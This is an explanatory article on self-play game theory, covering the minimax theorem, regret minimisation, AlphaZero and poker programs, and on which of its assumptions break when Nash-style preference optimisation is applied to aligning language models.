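# Which assumptions break when game-solving self-play methods are moved to language model alignment

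## What does self-play guarantee in games, and under what assumptions?

In self-play, a computer program learns by playing games against current or past copies of itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), two IBM researchers were early users of the method: Arthur Samuel for a checkers program in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro for a backgammon program that reached expert level in the 1990s. Later programs trained this way beat the strongest players, human or machine, at chess, Go and poker. One practical advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so even a small improvement changes who wins.

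Since 2023, researchers have applied the same mathematics to language model alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want. In their game, the moves are two answers to the same prompt, and a judge's preference between them decides who wins.

Self-play is also attractive because some forms of it come with a guarantee. In two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, they provably lead to play that no opponent can beat on average. The assumptions behind this proof hold almost perfectly for a game like chess, but they may not hold for a language model.

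### Rock-paper-scissors and the vocabulary of games

A payoff is the number a player receives when a game ends and tries to make large. For rock-paper-scissors, Balko (2025), in *Algorithmic game theory*, uses 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The table gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
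| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The player who chooses the column receives the negative of that number, so the game is zero-sum. If a win counted 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the two payoffs would always add up to 1. Such a constant-sum game differs from a zero-sum game only by a shift of the scores, and everything below holds for it too.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each move. Suppose a player throws rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, an opponent who always throws paper averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point per game. No other policy earns more against this player, so always throwing paper is the best response. But the best response to always throwing paper is always throwing scissors, the best response to that is always throwing rock, and the best response to that is always throwing paper again. A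 Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only one is for both players to throw each shape a third of the time. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium.

Another way to choose a policy is to compare only worst-case payoffs. Always-rock earns −1 against its most damaging opponent, the half-rock policy above earns −1/4, and the policy of one third each earns 0. The policy with the best worst-case payoff is the minimax policy. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent earns against it than in equilibrium play. The three policies have exploitability 1, 1/4 and 0.

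In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium policy and the minimax policy coincide, and this is no accident. Write u(x, y) for the row player's average payoff when the row player uses policy x and the column player uses policy y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves:

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = V

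The left side is the payoff the row player can secure by announcing a policy first, before the column player responds. The right side is the row player's payoff when the column player announces first. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces a single move can be beaten every time, but a player who announces "one third each" is at no disadvantage. The theorem extends this to all such games, so each player has a random policy they can announce first without doing worse. The textbook chapter in the University of Washington course materials calls V the value of the game. The row player has a policy that earns at least V against anyone, and the column player has one that concedes at most V to anyone.

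If the game favours neither side, or if the players take turns in the better seat, a player at equilibrium cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The drawback is that an equilibrium policy may not exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time never wins on average, even against someone who always throws rock. A player could switch to paper against that opponent, but would then be open to scissors. In larger games the drawback is smaller, because an opponent who makes real mistakes loses to the equilibrium policy anyway.

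### From low regret to equilibrium

Self-play can reach the equilibrium of poker, which nobody can write down by inspection, by giving each player a learning rule and letting the two players adapt to each other. A learning rule is good enough for this if it has low regret.

Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If an opponent in ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors threw rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice, always playing paper would have earned 6 − 2 = 4 points. A player who earned 1 point therefore has a regret of 3. This benchmark is modest because it requires the same choice in every round, rather than allowing the best move in each.

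A learning rule has low regret if, against any opponent, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero. One simple rule that achieves this keeps a weight for each move, cuts the weight whenever the move would have done badly, and plays each move with probability proportional to its weight. With N moves, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most 2√(T ln N) (Hoefer, 2019, *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*).

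Now let two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, proves the result in a few lines. Let xₜ and yₜ be the policies in round t, and let X and Y be the averages of these policies over all T rounds. Every sum below runs over the rounds. The row player's regret is the total for the best fixed policy minus the total earned:

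R₁ = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

The column player's payoff is −u, so the best fixed policy for that player is the one that makes the sum of u smallest:

R₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σ u(xₜ, y)

Add the two lines. The sum Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) appears once with a minus and once with a plus, and it cancels:

R₁ + R₂ = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − min over y of Σ u(xₜ, y)

This step uses the zero-sum property. The row player's gains equal the column player's losses, so the payoffs from the games actually played cancel out of the calculation.

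The last step is averaging. Facing y₁, y₂ and so on in turn earns a fixed policy the same total as facing the average Y for T rounds, because u is linear in each player's probabilities. Dividing by T therefore gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over x of u(x, Y) − min over y of u(X, y)

The right-hand side is the most that anyone can earn against Y minus the least that X can earn against any opponent. The value V lies between these two numbers. So X guarantees its player at least V − (R₁ + R₂)/T, Y concedes at most V + (R₁ + R₂)/T, and neither player could gain more than (R₁ + R₂)/T by switching strategies alone. As regret per round goes to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

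In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as Hoefer's, so each player's regret is at most 4√(T ln 3). After 10,000 rounds, the average policies are within about 0.084 points per game of equilibrium. Playing a hundred times as many rounds makes this bound ten times smaller, about 0.0084 after a million rounds.

The theorem covers the average of all the policies produced during training (the average iterate), but not the final policy (the last iterate), which may keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors forever. A program can play the average policy in a game of many moves by picking one of its past policies at random at the start and using it for the whole game.

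Farina proves the minimax theorem from the same idea. The row player uses a low-regret rule, while the column player sees each policy xₜ in advance and picks the most damaging reply. The row player's average payoff is then at most the left side of the theorem, the payoff for announcing first. Low regret also means that this average is nearly as high as the best fixed policy would earn against Y, the column player's average policy, and that payoff is at least the right side. The left side is therefore at least the right side minus the average regret per round, which goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The opposite inequality holds because announcing first can never help.

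### Same value, interchangeable policies

In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria also have the same value, V, and equilibrium policies are interchangeable. Both properties follow from a theorem, proved in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium in such a game if and only if both are minimax policies. If one training run finds the equilibrium (x, y) and another finds (x′, y′), then x and y′ are both minimax policies, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

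This is why a program can train only against itself and then play an unfamiliar opponent without knowing which equilibrium strategy the opponent is using, or whether it is using one at all.

Both properties disappear in the simplest game of coordination. Two drivers approach each other, and each picks a side of the road. In the version that LibreTexts' *Examples* presents, both get 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not:

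| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are three equilibria: both drive on the left, both drive on the right, or both toss a coin to choose a side. The first two are worth 1 point to each driver and the third is worth 1/2, so the equilibria no longer share a value. They are also no longer interchangeable. If one driver learns the policy from the left-hand equilibrium and the other learns the policy from the right-hand one, they crash every time, even though each has learned an equilibrium policy. Which side to use is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and a driver cannot deduce it from the payoffs.

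Worst-case reasoning also does badly in the driving game. A driver who keeps left with probability p is guaranteed only the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is largest at p = 1/2, so the minimax policy is to toss a coin.

The regret argument fails in the same place. Suppose two drivers both use the left side in two rounds out of three and both use the right side in the third. Each earns 1 point every round. Always choosing left, the best fixed choice, would have earned 2/3 per round, so both drivers have negative regret, which is better than the theorems require. Each driver's average policy is "left with probability 2/3". If they play these averages independently, they match with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and either driver could raise that to 2/3 by always choosing left. The averages are therefore not an equilibrium, and longer training in the same pattern would not make them one. The sum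 that used to cancel in the derivation now depends on how well the drivers coordinated, and averaging each policy separately discards that information.

Farina shows that even outside zero-sum games, when all players have low regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over combinations of moves such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the others follow the distribution. This guarantee applies only to the players' shared history, so it doesn't protect a player who takes a policy from that history and uses it against new opponents.

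### AlphaZero, Libratus and Pluribus

The three best-known families of results stand in quite different relations to this theory.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search then uses the network to explore continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training, and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules score the result as −1, 0 or 1. Training moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those of the search. The cycle then repeats with the updated network.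 Training for chess took 44 million games and nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero had "perfect knowledge of the game rules", which it used to work out the position after each candidate move, recognise the end of a game and score it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, adds that the design is general, but a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Silver and colleagues report match results but no convergence theorem. Chess is zero-sum and the minimax theorem applies to it, but nobody has proved that this training procedure finds the minimax policy.

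Libratus is much closer to the regret argument. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how it plays two-player Texas hold'em without a betting limit, a game with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. No computer can visit them all even once, so Libratus first solves a simplified game that has fewer bet sizes and groups similar hands together. It uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. In each simulated hand, one player tries the available actions and compares what each would have earned with what the current policy earns on average. Libratus adds the difference to that action's regret, and actions with higher regret become more likely next time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy converges to equilibrium.

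During play, Libratus computes finer policies for the situations it reaches, and Brown and Sandholm prove a second theorem about this step. If the program's estimates of what the opponent could earn in these situations are off by at most Δ, the resulting policy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best policy obtainable by changing play only there. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands by nearly 15 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

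Even this proof covers only parts of Libratus. The simplified game differs from real poker, and it discards information about some of the earlier cards to save memory, which the convergence proof does not allow for. When Libratus first reaches the third betting round, it also uses a quicker method that lacks the 2Δ guarantee, because that method works well in practice. Brown and Sandholm had tested this kind of shortcut on poker variants small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In one variant it produced a less exploitable policy than the safe method did, but in another it made the policy far more exploitable than leaving it unchanged would have.

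Pluribus, by the same two researchers, plays six-player poker. It learns by nearly the same algorithm, but no convergence proof exists for six players. Their winnings still sum to zero, so the cancellation in the derivation still works, but the averaging step fails. A player's payoff depends on what the other five do jointly in each round, and their separate averages do not reproduce that joint behaviour. Equilibrium would be a doubtful goal anyway. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

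Pluribus's developers gave up on equilibrium as the target and aimed to beat good players instead. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5, after a training run that would have cost about $144 in rented computing. This is good evidence that self-play can work where its theoretical guarantee does not apply, but weaker evidence that it will work in any other particular setting. Facebook AI (2019), which helped to develop Pluribus, notes that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail on very simple coordination games.

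A proof can also fail to carry over when the game meets its assumptions but the optimisation is inexact. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks by self-play in five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, each small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Most of the roughly 7,000 runs ended with a policy that a worst-case opponent could still exploit. In one game, the same settings reached an equilibrium from some random starting points but not others. Several of the algorithms were neural versions of methods that provably converge when every step is exact, but they did no better than general-purpose training methods without that theoretical basis. Brown and Sandholm suspect that a similar gap between proof and practice explains why people learned to beat programs that had at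 first beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

### The assumptions

The guarantee, together with the programs that come near to it, rests on six assumptions.

1. The rules are known. AlphaZero's search and the regret updates in poker both depend on working out what would have followed from moves that nobody played. As the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine, the successes came in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

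2. The payoffs are exact. Checkmate is worth 1 point by definition. If the recorded payoffs are wrong, the same algorithm converges just as reliably to the equilibrium of some other game.

3. There are two players, and their interests are strictly opposed. The cancellation needs the opposition, and the averaging step needs there to be only two. A shared value and interchangeable policies depend on both.

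4. The moves can be searched. Regret compares the chosen move with every alternative, including those a clever rival would find. AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 encoded chess moves, and Libratus had to shrink poker before it could do anything comparable.

5. Optimisation is nearly exact. The distance from equilibrium is (R₁ + R₂)/T, so the guarantee is only as good as the regret that the learners actually achieve.

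6. A minimax policy is what one wants. Against a poker opponent who is after one's money, it is. For two drivers who would both like to get home, it is a coin toss.

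## How does aligning a language model become a game?

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences has no opponent in it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings, turns scores into the probability that one answer beats another:

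P(y beats y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training then adjusts the language model to make this quantity large:

average of r(x, y) − τ KL(π, μ)

The policy in training is π, and μ is the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. KL(π, μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that μ would rarely give. The number τ sets the price of moving away. The best policy has a simple form:

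π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, solves this formula for the score. Any policy π implies a score for each answer, equal to τ log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model. But Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that DPO still assumes a Bradley–Terry score underlies every choice.

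### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose three people rank three answers, A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Preferences that run in a circle are called intransitive. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and adds that researchers have long argued over whether individuals have circular preferences. The example does not depend on that debate, because each person's preferences are consistent and the circle appears only when their votes are pooled.

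A reward model trained on such data still assigns each answer a score. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If A, B and C are equally common there, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win, each has an average win rate of 1/2. The model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, although one answer in each pair is preferred two to one.

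### The preference game

Munos and colleagues drop the score and keep the comparison. Their starting point is a preference function P(y beats y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. In practice the number comes from a judge, which may be a neural network that reads both answers at once or a language model with instructions to choose between them. The function has to satisfy one condition:

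P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ beats y | x)

So the order in which the judge sees the answers makes no difference, and an answer beats itself with probability 1/2. Averaging over prompts, and over the answers that two policies give, yields P(π beats π′), the chance that the judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The aim of training is the policy that solves

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π beats π′))

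This is the left side of von Neumann's minimax theorem, where the strategies are policies for answering prompts. One player receives P(π beats π′) and the other receives 1 minus that, so the game is constant-sum and the theorem applies. Both players have the same moves, and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs, so the value of the game is 1/2. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. With the three voters above, the game is rock-paper-scissors with 2/3 for a win and 1/3 for a loss, and the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as the minimax winner.

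The inner minimum makes this a game. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, contrast it with IPO, an earlier method that also works from pairwise preferences without a score but trains the policy to beat one fixed opponent. The resulting policy is a best response to that opponent but has no guarantee of how well it does against a stronger one.

If a single score explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that score, so playing the game loses nothing, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This holds only while the policy is free to choose any answer. Munos and colleagues give a case with three answers whose scores are log 9, log 2 and 0, in which the policy must give the worst answer exactly twice as often as the best one. Giving the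 best answer a third of the time and the worst two thirds of the time earns an average score of 0.73. Always giving the middle answer earns only 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first policy. A KL penalty also constrains the policy, though more softly, so maximising the score and playing the game can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

### Three groups and three answers

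Munos and colleagues' main example has three groups of people, each of which cares about a single comparison and is indifferent about the other two. The number ε controls how unequal the groups are:

| Group | Share of people | Share if ε = 0.1 | What it prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | 0.233 | Second answer over first |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 0.383 | First answer over third |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 0.383 | Third answer over second |

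Take ε = 0.1. Everyone in group 1 picks the second answer over the first, and the rest of the population splits evenly, so the second beats the first with probability 0.233 + 0.767/2 = 0.617. The same sum for the other pairs gives the full payoff table, where each entry is the probability that the row answer wins:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.692 |
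| Second | 0.617 | 0.5 | 0.308 |
| Third | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.5 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal win rates. If the three answers are equally common in the RLHF training data, their average win rates are the row averages: 0.525, 0.475 and 0.5. The Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce these are about 0.1, −0.1 and 0. With those scores, the reward model predicts that the first answer beats the second 55% of the time, but the true figure is 38%. A policy that maximises the score always gives the first answer, and a rival that always gives the second would beat it 61.7% of the time.

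A KL penalty makes the policy less extreme but doesn't correct the mistake. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, RLHF ends with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the least likely answer beats the most likely one.

The equilibrium gives the first and second answers with probability 0.383 each and the third with probability 0.233. Against this mixture, the first answer wins 0.383 × 0.5 + 0.383 × 0.383 + 0.233 × 0.692 ≈ 0.5 of the time, and so do the other two. Since no answer wins more than half the time, no rival policy can either. The probabilities equal the sizes of the groups, but the third answer's 0.233 is the share of group 1, which has no opinion about the third answer. This is because, as in any game of the rock-paper-scissors type, how often to play a move depends on the margin by which one of the other two beats the other.

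The two solutions also react differently to small changes in the population. When ε passes from just above zero to just below it, score maximisation switches from always giving the first answer to always giving the second, while the equilibrium still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time.

The scores also depend on the mix of answers in the data. Suppose the model has moved towards the first answer and now gives it 80% of the time, and the other two 10% each. The three answers' average win rates against that mix are 0.51, 0.57 and 0.37, so a reward model trained on fresh samples would rank the second answer highest. The preference function does not depend on the mix, at least with unlimited data and a perfect fit, because the probability that people prefer one given answer to another is the same however often the model produces either.

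### Staying near the reference policy

Munos and colleagues also define a version of the game with a KL penalty on each player:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

The game penalizes each player for its distance from the reference policy because a learned judge may be accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because a developer may want to stay near a model already known to be safe. Each player's penalty is subtracted from its own payoff and added to the other's, so the two payoffs still add up to 1.

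The penalty also leaves exactly one equilibrium. Without it there can be many, because if everybody finds two answers equally good and better than all the rest, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. With the penalty, suppose two different policies were both equilibria. Equilibria in constant-sum games are interchangeable, so each policy would be a best response to the first. But the penalty on a blend of the two is always smaller than the average of their separate penalties, so the blend would be a better response than either, which is a contradiction.

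Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the equilibrium in one line. In terms of probabilities it is

π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) exp(P(y beats π* | x)/τ)

This is the RLHF solution from the start of the section, with the score r(x, y) replaced by the answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy π*. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula describes the solution but doesn't give a direct way to compute it. In the three-group example, with equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.1, the solution has probabilities of about 0.40, 0.31 and 0.28. A larger τ moves them closer to a third each, and a smaller τ moves them closer to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

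### How the algorithms find it

Nobody can write out the payoff table for a real prompt, since it would have a row for every possible answer. The algorithms below all start from the rule of low-regret learning, which raises the weight of moves that do well:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp(η P(y beats π_t | x))

Here π_t is the policy after t rounds and η is the step size. An answer's win rate against the current policy takes the place of the reward score in RLHF, but it changes as the policy changes. In the three-group example, the first answer becomes more likely at first because it has the highest win rate against an even mixture. As it becomes more common, the second answer's win rate rises, and the updates start to make the first answer less likely. For this reason, Swamy and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF might also approach the minimax winner on average if developers collected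 new comparisons and updated the reward model often enough.

The regret argument for poker used two learners. For language models, this would mean holding two very large networks in memory and training them against each other, which tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO needs only one. If both learners use the same algorithm and starting policy, each faces an identical opponent in the first round and, because the game is symmetric, gets the same feedback. They therefore make the same update and remain identical in every later round, so the second learner can be left out. The bound on the distance from equilibrium, (R₁ + R₂)/T, becomes 2R/T, where R is the single learner's regret.

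The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs. The share of comparisons an answer wins becomes its reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues tested this method on simulated control tasks and left language models for later work.

**SPPO.** Wu and colleagues developed a method for language models independently and, confusingly, gave it the same full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization. It replaces the reinforcement learning step with a regression. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives

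log(π_{t+1}(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) = η P(y beats π_t | x) − log Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z exactly would take a sum over every possible answer. Wu and colleagues put η/2 in place of log Z, which is right if answers win about half of their comparisons. They then train the new policy π to make the two sides agree, by minimising the average of

[log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − η(P̂(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2)]²

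P̂ is an estimate, the answer's average win rate against a handful of answers sampled from the current policy. If η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time should become exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times as likely, one that wins 30% of the time should become 0.82 times as likely, and one that wins half the time should stay as likely as it was. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. DPO can therefore widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

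**Direct Nash Optimization.** Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim at the same updated policy but get rid of Z in the way DPO does, by working with pairs. For answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the update rule implies

(1/η) × [log(π_{t+1}(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π_{t+1}(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x))] = P(y₁ beats π_t | x) − P(y₂ beats π_t | x)

Training applies σ to both sides and fits the left side to the right. If the two answers win 70% and 40% of their comparisons against the current policy, the target is σ(0.7 − 0.4) ≈ 0.57. The version that Rosset and colleagues ran on a real model is cruder, because it keeps only pairs with a clear winner and sets the target to 1. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as a form of DPO repeated on the model's own fresh answers.

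**Nash-MD.** The updates so far limit how far the policy moves in one round, but not how far it travels in total. *RSPO* (2025) raises this problem for SPPO, whose policy can end up a long way from the reference policy after several rounds, where the judge may be unreliable. Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, is built for the game with the KL penalty. Before each update it forms a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

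m_t(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y | x)^(ητ)

The mixture then serves both as the starting point of the update and as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ m_t(y | x) exp(η P(y beats m_t | x))

The mixture multiplies probabilities, whereas an ordinary average adds them. Suppose the current policy gives an answer with probability 0.4, the reference policy gives it with probability 0.0001, and both have equal weight. The ordinary average is about 0.2, but the mixture gives √(0.4 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.006 before rescaling. An answer that the reference policy would almost never give therefore stays rare in the opponent's play. Online mirror descent, a more standard method, starts its update from the same mixture but plays against the current policy. Munos and colleagues also use the mixture as the opponent, and they prove that the last iterate of Nash-MD, not just the average, approaches the equilibrium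 when the policy is a table of probabilities.

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling whole answers from the mixture takes too much computation, so the implementation mixes the two models' probabilities for each next token instead. This produces a slightly different opponent, and Munos and colleagues do not analyse the difference. The mixing weight can be set from 0, where the model plays against itself, to 1, where it plays against the fixed reference policy.

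### The game compared with Go

In the preference game, each player gives one answer without seeing the other's, and the judge then compares the two. In this respect the game is closer to rock-paper-scissors than to Go, where players take turns and see each other's moves. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, it has an enormous number of possible answers.

| | Go | Preference game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Fix the legal moves, the next position, the end of the game and the winner | Fix how text grows, one token after another, but not which answer is better |
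| Move | One stone on the board | One complete answer to the prompt |
| Result | A win or a loss, which follows from the rules | The probability that the judge prefers one answer to the other |
| Opponent | A copy of the program, playing the other colour | A copy of the model, or a mixture of it with the reference policy, answering the same prompt |

The user does not appear in the right-hand column. Both players are language models, each trying to write the answer that the judge will prefer. A user supplies the prompt, which neither player chooses, and people's preferences enter only through the judge. In the theoretical result that no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy, "opponent" means another model answering the same prompt.

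## What does it mean to win a preference game?

In chess, one player's win is the other's loss because both want the same point. The preference game is constant-sum only because its payoff is a comparison, not because anyone's interests conflict. The two players' chances of being preferred add up to 1, however good or bad their answers are. If a person instead rated each answer from 0 to 1 and each player received its own answer's rating, two good answers could both score 0.9, and neither player's best move would depend on what the other wrote.

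A model playing against a copy of itself always scores exactly 1/2, because swapping the two copies changes nothing. This holds whether the model gets every medical question right or every one wrong. A chess program also scores 1/2 against itself, but the whole aim in chess is to beat other players. A user who asks a medical question wants a correct answer, whether or not another model would have given a worse one.

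Exploitability has the same limitation. If a model can produce only bad answers to a prompt, some mixture of bad answers is the equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero. Cai and colleagues call a small duality gap (twice the exploitability in this game) "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". A small gap means that no available rival wins much more than half of its comparisons, which is weaker than "alignment" suggests.

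### A slim majority and a strong minority

Comparisons also hide how much people care. Suppose two groups of people value two answers, A and B, as follows:

| | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 51% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 49% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.306 | 0.745 |

If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons. The equilibrium policy gives A every time, because any policy that sometimes gives B loses to one that never does. Yet B's average value is more than twice A's. Switching from A to B would lower the value for each member of group 1 by only 0.1 and raise it for each member of group 2 by 1.

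Ordinary RLHF also leads to a policy that always gives A, because a reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A higher by log(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 and the policy maximises the score. The data already lack any measure of how strongly people hold their preferences, because the developers asked only which answer they preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even universal indifference can look the same as strong disagreement. Each answer wins half of the comparisons if everyone is indifferent, and also if half the people love one answer and the other half love the other.

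Inconsistent choices can give some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is the value that person puts on an answer and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With β = 10, members of group 1 choose A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while members of group 2 almost always choose B. A then wins just 37% of comparisons, and the equilibrium gives B. A wins a majority only when β is above about 39, where a person picks the better of two answers 0.1 apart in value about 98% of the time. But noise does not solve the problem in general. Halpern and colleagues point out that, because σ is nonlinear, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in which answer has the higher average value.

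### What majority support guarantees

A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer in a head-to-head comparison. If one exists, a policy that always gives it wins more than half of its comparisons against any other policy, so that policy is the only equilibrium. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two answers are tied, a Condorcet winner must exist for an equilibrium policy to always give the same answer.

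A Condorcet winner can exist even when some preferences run in a circle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, but a fourth answer beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The equilibrium policy always gives the fourth answer. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy mixes at least three answers. It can't mix just two, because one of them would beat the other, and a rival who always gave the stronger one would win more than half the time.

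The Smith set extends the idea to cases without a single winner. It is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that answer. Otherwise, if there are no ties, its members beat one another in a circle. A follow-up by the same team, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), restates their theorem that the equilibrium never gives an answer outside the Smith set.

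It is harder to say how often a Condorcet winner exists. Liu and colleagues analyse a model in which each of m people ranks n answers at random, with some answers more likely to rank high. As n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three people and a little faster for larger groups. They conclude that the preference game will usually preserve minority preferences by mixing answers, whereas RLHF without a KL penalty tends to collapse to a single answer.

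This conclusion depends on keeping the panel small while the number of answers grows. In the same model, the chance that a randomly chosen person ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A large enough population would therefore have a Condorcet winner, the answer people are most likely to rank highly. The circular preferences in a panel of three or five people may be mostly sampling noise. Liu and colleagues' simulation with three answers is more informative about whole populations. They divided people among the six possible rankings in random proportions, and about 6% of these populations had circular preferences.

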